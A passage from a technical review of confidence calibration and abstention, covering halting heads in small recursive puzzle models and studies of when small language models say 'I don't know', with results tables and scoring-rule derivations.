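The variant that did best on familiar values did worst on unfamiliar ones. High accuracy on familiar problems doesn't show how far a model can be trusted on others, and confidence calibrated on familiar problems could be badly wrong on unfamiliar ones. For example, if the Tiny Recursive Model's average confidence stayed at 98.8% on the larger, unfamiliar values, its calibration error on them would be at least 0.626.

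Nobody knows whether it would stay that high, because the study did not measure confidence. The researchers turned off halting for the main evaluation and used the halting head only to break ties between ARC-AGI answers with equal votes. The models have trained halting heads, so recording the logits would take just one more test run. A program can also check any answer by calculating its value, so it can accept every right answer when a problem has several. For example, if a hidden operator combines two 2s to make 4, both plus and times are correct.

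Some unfamiliar problems are no harder for these models than familiar ones. The same study tested models on Conway's Game of Life, where a fixed rule determines which cells of a grid live or die at each step, and the model has to predict the grid after a given number of steps. The paper's own model scored 66.1% on familiar conditions and 65.8% on unfamiliar ones, which included new starting patterns and predictions up to ten steps further ahead than in training. A halting head that became less confident on all unfamiliar inputs would withhold right answers here without good reason, so it needs to become less confident only where accuracy drops.

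Models can make different kinds of mistakes on unfamiliar puzzles, as well as more of them. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, which are not recursive reasoning models, on planning puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. On a task about rearranging stacks of blocks, the best model's success rate fell from 97.3% on familiar sizes to 81.0% on larger ones. For another model, GPT-2, 80 to 92% of failures on familiar sizes came from going round in circles, but over 91% of failures on larger puzzles were illegal moves. A confidence score that had learned to recognise loops would have missed most of the failures on larger puzzles.

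### Puzzles with no right answer

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how confident a recursive reasoning model is on unsolvable puzzles. The standard training sets contain no such puzzles, so the halting head is never trained on a case where every possible grid is wrong. It is trained on many wrong grids, though, and it might reject an unsolvable puzzle because the recursion never reaches a state that looks solved.

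Some of Shi and colleagues' experiments come close to such a test, although they had a different purpose. Whenever Input-Conditioned Search writes a wrong tentative digit into a Sudoku, it creates a puzzle with no solution. About 74% of the digits proposed for the 4,320 Sudokus on which the model kept failing were wrong. If the head often accepted grids for these impossible puzzles, the search would return many wrong answers. In a test on 49,152 Sudokus, an ordinary run of 20 steps got about 5,970 wrong, while the search with tentative digits got about 120 wrong. This suggests that the head rarely accepts a wrong grid when the puzzle has no solution.

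But the model doesn't always treat the false digit as a clue. Shi and colleagues took 431 Sudokus that the model could solve and added 16 different wrong digits to each, one at a time. When the model started from scratch with the false digit in place, it overwrote the digit and gave the original solution in 15.1% of the 6,896 cases. When they added the digit after the model had already settled on the solution, it kept that solution every time. They don't report halting logits for these runs. A high logit would be a mistake if the added digit counts as a real clue, but it might be useful if the digit is a typing error.

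Other solvers fail more visibly. An early neural network for Sudoku, described in *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits*, solved only about half of the puzzles in a newspaper collection's hardest category. When it failed, its neurons ended up with unequal firing rates, so a user could immediately see that it had found no solution. The message-passing model of Salvatori and colleagues would presumably run out of time on an impossible puzzle, but a time-out doesn't show whether the puzzle is impossible or just too hard for the model.

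A proper test would require few resources. A researcher could take 1,000 Sudokus that a trained model solves and make four versions of each: the original, one with a clue removed so that exactly two grids fit, one with a false digit added, and one with a correct digit added. The last version controls for the change in the number of clues when a digit is added. An ordinary Sudoku solver can confirm how many solutions each version has. The researcher would then record the halting logit after a standard pass, and the grids and logits from a set of noisy rollouts.

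On the version with two solutions, a reliable head would give both grids high logits, however the votes were split. On the version with a false digit, it would give every grid a negative logit, including the original solution. False digits that repeat a digit in the same row, column or block are much easier to detect than those whose contradiction appears only after several deductions, so the two kinds should be analysed separately. If the head accepted none of 1,000 impossible puzzles, its true acceptance rate on such puzzles would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

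## How small language models behave when they do not know

Unlike a recursive puzzle model, a language model can write "I don't know." The small models discussed here mostly have 2 to 8 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as a Tiny Recursive Model but few enough to run on a laptop. They often fail because they lack knowledge rather than because they reason badly.

Saying "I don't know" often is easy, so what matters is whether a model says it at the right times. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measure this with the difference between two shares:

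$$J = P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{answer would be wrong}) - P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{answer would be right})$$

J is 1 if a model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to correctness. Illouz's counts for the halting head give a J of 0.99 on Sudoku-Extreme and 0.875 on the pencil-puzzle validation set. The language models below score far lower.

### Offering "I don't know" as an option

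*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models: Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections, ranging from common sense to graduate-level science, without writing out any reasoning. It answered every question twice, first with four options and then with a fifth, "I don't know", inserted at a random position.

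The models almost never chose the new option. The paper's counts add up to 21 such choices on the 644 questions they had first answered wrongly, and 11 on the 956 they had answered correctly. But its presence often made them switch to a different ordinary option, which happened for 301 of the wrong answers (47%) and 138 of the right ones (14%). The Second Guess method therefore treats any change of answer as an abstention.

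The researchers compared it with two other cheap methods. In one, the model sees its own answer and says whether it is correct. The other withholds answers with unusually high token entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over several possible next tokens. The counts in this table follow from the published results:

| Method | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
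|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 956 | 644 | 100% | 59.8% |
| Model checks its own answer | 864 | 521 | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Entropy cutoff | 883 | 512 | 87.2% | 63.3% |
| Second Guess | 807 | 322 | 70.6% | 71.5% |

Second Guess withholds 50% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, a difference (J) of 0.34. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, the method raises the total score from 312 to 485. If each wrong answer cancels more than about 2.5 right ones, the models would score higher by never answering. The method reduces errors most on SuperGPQA, the hardest collection, but the answers it releases there still include more wrong ones (101) than right ones (89).

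The paper's main measure is composite risk, the share of questions on which the system either releases a wrong answer or withholds a right one. Second Guess lowers it by 10.8 percentage points and self-checking by 7.7. The self-checking figure seems too high, because composite risk equals the plain error rate in every self-checking result, which seems to leave out the right answers it withheld. On one collection of questions, Llama released 80 right answers without the check and 58 with it, yet its composite risk is given as 9%. Counting the lost answers would shrink self-checking's overall improvement to about 2 points, widening Second Guess's lead. Mistral, by contrast, withheld too few answers when it checked itself. It approved 399 of its 400 answers, 172 of which were wrong.

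Second Guess still helped after Qwen and Llama were fine-tuned on the question collections. It lowered composite risk by 8 points, while the entropy cutoff on the original prompt lowered it by only 0.6. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal explain that fine-tuning makes the models more confident on those questions, so entropy is a weaker sign of whether they are right.

It isn't clear how much the words "I don't know" contribute to these results. Adding a fifth option also changes the positions and letters of the others, and small models may be sensitive to that. A fair control would insert a meaningless option or reshuffle the original four, but the study did neither. Like agreement between noisy rollouts, the method also misses wrong answers that are stable, and half of the wrong answers in this study were.

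### Stating rewards in the prompt

Zong and colleagues tried to encourage abstention by describing a scoring system in the prompt. In their main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The prompt also asks for a numerical confidence and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. None of this changes the model's weights. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether its answer would have been right.

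With rewards α for a right answer and γ for abstaining, and a penalty β for a wrong answer, answering pays on average if

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

This threshold is 0.7 in the main version. The table shows how Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) did on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure facts. The two ranking methods release as many answers as I-CALM does, so the comparison is fair.

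| How the system decides | Coverage | Selective accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions about abstaining | 96.3% | 31.7% | 0.05 |
| Prompt says to answer "I don't know" when uncertain | 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.01 |
| Rank answers by token probability | 44.7% | 39.5% | 0.15 |
| Rank answers by stated confidence | 44.7% | 42.9% | 0.28 |
| I-CALM | 44.7% | 48.5% | 0.49 |

I-CALM is clearly the best of these at choosing which answers to withhold. Llama 3.1 never or almost never picked "I don't know" from a list of options, but a plain instruction made Llama 3 say it in response to nearly every question. The models and questions differ, but it seems the wording of a prompt can affect how often a small model abstains far more than the model's knowledge does.

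I-CALM's results look worse under the scoring system stated in the prompt. A model that never answered would earn 40 points per 100 questions, while Llama would earn about 21. The two commercial models in the main comparison would also earn less than 40, with GPT-5 mini at about 34 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at about 37. When they do answer, all three models are right less than 70% of the time.

The models respond to the rewards without working out what they imply. Zong and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 mini with extreme values. With the usual rewards, the model withheld 48.1% of the answers that would have been wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.7 to 0.994, but the model then withheld 47.4%. A reward of 40 points for abstaining had a larger effect, but the model still gave 67.7% of its right answers,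 even though abstaining would always have scored higher.

When the rewards were removed from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and J fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Without the request to state a confidence, it answered only 25%, and J fell to 0.30. Of the prompt's parts, the five principles improved Llama's results the most, more than the rewards did. The full prompt gave the highest J in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question collection, which included tests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

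Even with this prompt, Llama's stated confidence is useless as a probability. Llama gets 48.5% of its released answers right, and its calibration error on them is 0.497. If all of that error is overconfidence, its average stated confidence is about 98%.

### Missing and misleading evidence

Many systems give a small model passages from a search engine so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. The model should abstain if the passages don't contain the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested whether three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1) do this on two collections of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

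Each question came with five passages, and Setiawan varied their contents. In the supportive condition, all five contained the evidence. In the missing condition, all five were on related topics but lacked the answer. The misleading condition was the same except for one passage, in which a wrong name, year or number replaced the right answer. For example, when the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the altered passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

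The table shows how often the models gave an answer under five policies, averaged over models and collections. The first three differ only in the prompt. The last two also have the model answer from memory, without any passages, and use this second answer as a check when the model is confident in it.

| Policy | Evidence missing | Misleading passage | Supportive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passages | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
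| Also abstain if the passages are insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the two answers disagree | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The first two columns count both right and wrong answers. In the misleading condition, 59.6% of answers across all five policies repeated the planted error, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right. The worst case with an explicit instruction to abstain was Llama on Natural Questions, which answered no questions when the evidence was missing but 74.3% when one passage was misleading.

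The prompts partly explain this. They instruct the models to answer using only the passages, and a person who followed that instruction would also write "Anne Archer". From memory, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they could rarely have recognized that a passage was wrong. Setiawan similarly suggests that the prompt makes a model check whether the evidence is sufficient, and that false evidence can be sufficient.

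Unlike a false digit in a Sudoku, a single altered passage may not contradict anything else the model is given. This is consistent with the models abstaining on 81.7% of the misleading cases in HotpotQA but 52.4% in Natural Questions. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, so a swapped name often leaves facts that no longer connect. Setiawan offers this explanation as a hypothesis.

The two policies that use memory catch most of the misleading passages, but they also withhold many correct answers. When the evidence is good, the first withholds about half of the answers the model would otherwise get right, and the second withholds 31%. Both also fail when memory and the altered passage give the same wrong answer. Setiawan presents them as diagnostic tests rather than policies to deploy, and suggests that a better check would come from outside the model, such as a second independent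 search.

### Does reasoning help?

In Setiawan's test, reasoning in writing did little to stop models from answering when they didn't know. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about the evidence lowered the answer rate on misleading passages by less than 4 points. It also made the models withhold 5.3% of the answers they had got right with good evidence.

Training a model to reason may even make it worse at abstaining. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues released in June 2025, tests models on questions they should decline to answer, such as those with a false premise or a missing detail. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so this may not hold for current ones. The three studies above can't confirm or rule out this effect, because none compares the same model before and after reasoning training.

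When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also measure its internal state or answer probabilities every few sentences, and treat a high value as a sign that the model now knows the answer. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, warn that this signal can appear too early. They wanted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, to stop once it knew the answer. The model typically writes about twice as much as it needs for its confidence to level off. Stopping at the best moment would raise its accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%, because the extra reasoning changes a right answer to a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and corrects a wrong answer on only 5.1%.

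Their first probe measured the probability that the model gave to the first token of the correct answer. On easy problems, it often reported high confidence before the model had done any work. In 93 to 100% of these cases, the text up to that point contained neither the correct answer nor the answer that the model later gave. The probe was apparently responding to what answers of that format usually start with. (It also needs the correct answer, so it could only ever be a research tool.)

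Jayabahu and Adeleke replaced it with a more direct test. They cut off the model's reasoning partway through, made it answer immediately, and graded the answer. On the AMC problems, which come from a harder mathematics competition, the results largely supported the probe. When the model was stopped at a point where the probe indicated confidence, it answered correctly 86% of the time, compared with 16% when it had to answer without any reasoning. The probe can therefore be informative on hard problems even though it is nearly meaningless on easy ones.

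They also rejected a second signal, which compared the model's internal state on right and wrong answers and separated the two with a high AUROC of 0.955. The separation was just as good at the embedding layer, before the network had computed anything, so the signal must have come from surface features of the text. Such a score could still help a user abstain on kinds of problem that the model usually gets wrong, but it wouldn't help detect a mistake on a problem that looks easy. The same control would be worth running on halting heads, by checking how well the puzzle alone predicts success.

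### Inkling 2 Mini

Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, combines written reasoning with a limited form of recursion. It has 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them for each token. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a Russian news report on the release, the model has 24 layers and runs the middle twelve three times, so each token passes through the equivalent of 48 layers. The number of passes is fixed, so the model has no halting head, unlike RecurTrace.

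AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures the model's tendency to guess. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and abstaining scores zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports an accuracy of 40% and a hallucination rate of 63% for the older, larger Inkling, which gives 40 − 0.63 × 60 ≈ 2 points, the same as its published score. The non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate. It does not measure how many right answers a model withholds, so a model that never answered would score 100%.

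Press coverage put this rate at 63.4% for Inkling 2 Mini and 71.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, a conventional model of about the same total size. If these unconfirmed figures are right, Inkling 2 Mini gives a wrong answer to about 37 of every 100 questions that it can't answer correctly, and Qwen to about 29.

The difference can't be attributed to looping, because the two models come from different companies and had different training, and Qwen uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token. A research version of Inkling 2 Mini in which the number of passes can vary gives a better comparison. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines, 2026) reports that more passes, up to ten, improved this model's results on a test of serial reasoning but not on AA-Omniscience. The company's explanation is that looping helps a model to reason but doesn't let its weights store more facts.

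That result doesn't quite answer the question about abstention either, because the AA-Omniscience score depends on both what a model knows and how willing it is to guess. A model could abstain more often when it doesn't know, lose a few right answers by doing so, and end up with the same score. Thinking Machines has released the research version, so anyone can measure its hallucination rate and accuracy separately at each number of passes.

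## Training small language models to state their confidence

Small language models guess far too often, and prompts only partly fix this. Training might do better, but the usual way of training a reasoning model encourages guessing. Reinforcement learning normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake. A guess with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, guessing a random date for a stranger's birthday gets an average reward of 1/365, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

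### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive is why language models still make confident false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so a developer who tunes a model for them is rewarded for bluffing. They propose keeping the benchmarks but stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. This makes t the threshold in the abstention rule given earlier. For a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

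One reply is that scoring is only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some rate of false statements, which bad incentives then amplify. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to imitate that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But a model that always abstains makes no false statements, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why a model answers instead of abstaining. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to another cause, training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. New benchmark scoring would not remove this cause.

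A more practical objection is that better incentives may not produce useful abstention. In an early phase of their work, Terven and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, each once with the ordinary reward and once with a reward that penalises mistakes. They then scored all the resulting models with penalties. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B scored about −13.6 points per 100 questions with the ordinary reward, and SmolLM2-1.7B scored about −37.1. Training with the penalised reward raised these scores to −0.4 and −3.4. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that the ordinary reward does harm, but even after training with penalties, both models would have scored higher by never answering.

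### Rewarding an honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model write a probability q after its answer and include that number in the reward. Let r be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = r - (q - r)^2$$

Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right. If the model states q = 0.3, it earns 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when the answer is right and −0.3² = −0.09 when it is wrong. The average is

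$$0.3 \times 0.51 - 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.09$$

If the model states q = 0.9 instead, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong:

$$0.3 \times 0.99 - 0.7 \times 0.81 = -0.27$$

For any true chance p, the average reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

As with any proper scoring rule, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This reward doesn't teach the model to abstain, because a guess with p = q = 0.3 still has a higher expected reward than a hopeless answer with q = 0, which earns 0. But the guess now comes with its probability, so the user can decide whether to accept it.

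Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the logarithmic loss used for halting heads, an honest answer earns on average

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.3 this is about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would do better to give one whenever p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic reward on a toy task, predicting the next draw from five options. The model trained with it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was 0%. With the squared error, accuracy was 34.4%. On ordinary questions the logarithmic reward did not cause this behavior, though it gave slightly lower accuracy.

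A halting head can use the logarithmic loss without this danger, because its training treats the correctness of the grid as a fixed label.

### What the reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. To create real uncertainty, they removed some or all of the necessary evidence from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not been trained on, which cover trivia, common sense, mathematics and science. The table compares it with the same model trained on the ordinary reward. In the third and fourth rows, confidence comes from a separately trained classifier or from the probabilities of the words in the answer.

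| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary reward, word probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
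| Reward with squared error, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward nearly eliminates the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error falls by more than half to 0.21, which is still too large for a user to compute a threshold from the penalty alone. A second model, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, shows much the same pattern. Replacing the ordinary reward with the new one lowers its calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 elsewhere. Its accuracy falls from 72.9% to 72.7% on mathematics and from 52.5% to 50.9% elsewhere.

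The separation of right answers from wrong ones also improved, but less impressively. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's word probabilities rank answers slightly better than the trained confidence does. These probabilities are far too high, but rescaling could correct that. The trained confidence has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, where it also separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the classifier.

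Before stating a confidence, the model also writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. This analysis helps less than the reward does. With the reward but no analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA is 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis only lowers its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Learning to abstain or learning to select

A system can also decide for itself whether to abstain. Terven and colleagues compared the separate scorer described earlier, which they call a learned selector, with a learned policy. Both start from the somewhat larger Qwen3-14B. For the policy, they trained the model that writes the answers, using reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing well between an answer and "IDK".

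The researchers trained the selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then rescaled its output on 500 other questions. The baseline uses the probabilities the original model gives to "True" and "False" when asked about its answer. As before, a right answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one scores −τ, and the table averages the scores over thresholds τ of 0.65 and 0.85. The researchers did not refit anything for NQ-Open, whose questions come from Natural Questions.

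| System | TriviaQA coverage | Error rate among released answers | Score per 100 questions | NQ-Open coverage | Error rate among released answers | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Best of four learned policies | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Own judgement, raw | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.52 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −22.94 |
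| Own judgement, rescaled | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Learned selector, rescaled | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

All four policies did much better than the untrained model, but on TriviaQA even the best scored below the simple rescaled judgement. Results varied too much between training runs to establish which recipe was best. The policies also barely responded to the penalty. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the best policy's coverage by only 2 percentage points.

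Part of the reason may be that this kind of training compares each attempt with the average of the others. If every attempt is an answer, each earns r − τ, and the difference from the average is

$$(r_i - \tau) - (\bar r - \tau) = r_i - \bar r$$

The model learns how heavily mistakes are penalized only when it answers in some attempts and abstains in others, because otherwise the threshold cancels out.

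Rescaling the model's own judgement raised the TriviaQA score by about 10 points, from a clear loss to a small gain. The selector added almost 2 more because it separates right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.852 instead of 0.779). As a control, Terven and colleagues rescaled the original judgement using the selector's 8,000 labelled answers, which gained nothing over rescaling with the usual 500. The extra labels helped only a scorer that could learn something new about the questions and answers. The selector's three training runs took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve policy runs.

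On NQ-Open the selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648 for the original judgement, but its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 33.8% were. Some of these may be grading errors, since a review of 150 responses from the two collections found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. After the researchers corrected the reviewed cases, the selector's NQ-Open score was −0.40, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so it may do about as well as never answering.

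### What self-training does to confidence

Developers also train models on text the models wrote. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tests how this affects confidence. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated the process for five rounds. The paper calls this recursive self-training, which is unrelated to recursion on a hidden state. The researchers measured the model's confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions.

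The original model was right 57.3% of the time, with an average confidence of 96.3%. They corrected this with a temperature T, which divides the score $\ell_k$ of each option before the model converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing which option is most probable. A temperature of about 10.5 reduced the calibration error from 0.391 to 0.074.

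Five rounds of self-training hardly changed accuracy (56.7%) or AUROC, which went from 0.711 to 0.704. But with the temperature held fixed, average confidence rose to 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. Calibration got slightly worse, and refitting the temperature on labelled questions didn't repair it. The calibration error was 0.090 with the old temperature and 0.089 with the new one.

Rescaling helped much more when training had shifted confidence further. In one variant, the researchers replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers, which made it underconfident and raised the error to 0.192. Rescaling with a new temperature lowered the error to 0.074. For Qwen3-8B trained only on reference answers, rescaling lowered the error from 0.247 to 0.057. Neither correction needed labels, because the researchers chose each temperature to match the average uncertainty of the original,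 calibrated model.

Self-training also lowered accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, from 86.7% (104 of 120) to 80.0% (96 of 120). Calibration error mostly doesn't reflect this damage. If each mistake cancels four right answers, the score on these questions falls from 40 to 0. These are the answers a cautious user would release, and lowering all the confidences together wouldn't identify the new mistakes.

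Sumit and colleagues traced the growing confidence to training the model on each answer twice and to leaving out unlikely words when sampling the answers. When they did neither, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed level, although they ran this version only once. In theory, training a model on exact samples from its own distribution shouldn't move it in any particular direction.

Changing the loss can improve separation. With a focal loss, which puts less weight on words that the model already predicts confidently, the AUROC after rescaling was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard procedure. However, the researchers could not rule out that training less would have had the same effect.

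### Better separation or only better numbers?

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B to state how likely their answers to multiple-choice medical questions about images were to be right. Each model first answered every training question ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. The researchers repeated this with a black image in place of the real one, and with different wrong options. The loss trained the models to lower their confidence by as much as their accuracy fell when the image was blacked out.

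They report that calibration error fell by at least 60% and that separation improved by at least 26%, averaged over three test collections. The averages combine very different results. The differences are visible when each trained model is compared with one that, like Model A earlier, always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. If that accuracy is a, the Brier score is a(1 − a). The table includes three models that Damani and colleagues trained with their reward.

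| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC without confidence training | AUROC with it | Brier score with it | Brier score of constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.235 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.3% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.8% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.236 |
| MedGemma-4B, familiar images | 80.5% | 0.628 | 0.926 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
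| MedGemma-4B, new collection | 46.3% | 0.533 | 0.640 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedGemma-4B, hardest collection | 23.4% | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.257 | 0.179 |

Only two of the six results are clearly better than giving every answer the same confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the Brier score is 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one, but a constant confidence would achieve more than four fifths of that improvement. On the hardest medical collection, MedGemma's calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.184, which made its stated confidence much less misleading. Its AUROC stayed near 0.5, however, so that confidence was still useless for deciding which answers to release.

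MedGemma's result on familiar images shows that training can greatly improve separation. This improvement was the most useful result in the study, but calibration error alone does not show it, since that error rose slightly, from 0.146 to 0.184. Accuracy on those images also rose by 10 points, so the model had learned about the images as well as about its own mistakes.

Training can also use the model's own judgement instead of labelled answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026) does this while the model is in use. When the questions start to differ from earlier ones, the method asks a frozen copy of the model whether the model's answers are true, and trains the model to state confidence closer to the probabilities the copy gives. Across four small models, this reduced calibration error by 56 to 78% while training on 6 to 26% of the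 questions. The result is limited by the quality of the judgement the model could already make. Hedna lists a trade-off between calibration and separation among the limitations.

Most of the improvement in these studies therefore comes from more accurate confidence scores. The scores separate correct from incorrect answers better when the scorer has useful evidence and enough labelled mistakes to learn from, and this improvement is usually largest on questions like those in training. Damani and colleagues' reward is a partial exception, because Qwen2.5-7B trained with it kept an average AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar datasets.

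### What could carry over to models without language

Squared-error rewards would add little to a Tiny Recursive Model because its halting head already learns from a proper scoring rule and gets an exact training signal at every supervision step, rather than learning from sampled attempts. A learned abstention policy looks even less promising, because Qwen3-14B responded weakly to penalties and the selector beat it using little compute.

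The selector is the most promising idea to borrow. It would extend the earlier suggestion of training a new head on a frozen model's answers to unseen puzzles. A second small network would take the puzzle and the whole proposed grid as input, instead of the frozen model's states. On mazes, the existing head sometimes gives a wrong path a higher logit than a right one. Rescaling the logits can't reverse that order, but the second network might if it can learn to recognise a detour.

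The method of Senoglu and colleagues would also work without language. Replacing the all-or-nothing label with the share of noisy rollouts that solve a puzzle would extract more information from each of the thousand base puzzles. Because this target would describe the noisy procedure, the resulting confidence would apply to a random rollout, not to the standard pass.

A recursive model has no direct counterpart to the written analysis, but the analysis matters less than the reward. Damani and colleagues found that the analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predict whether an answer was right, while a classifier with 7 billion did about as well without it. A halting head is far weaker than any of these classifiers, so it probably depends even more on what the recursion has already computed.

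Temperature scaling carries over directly, since dividing a halting logit by a constant requires no language. Choosing the constant without labels is riskier. Sumit and colleagues choose it to restore the model's earlier level of uncertainty, which made sense because accuracy had barely changed. On a harder kind of puzzle, the model should be less certain, and restoring the old level would keep it overconfident. Choosing the constant with a few hundred labelled puzzles of the new kind would be safer.
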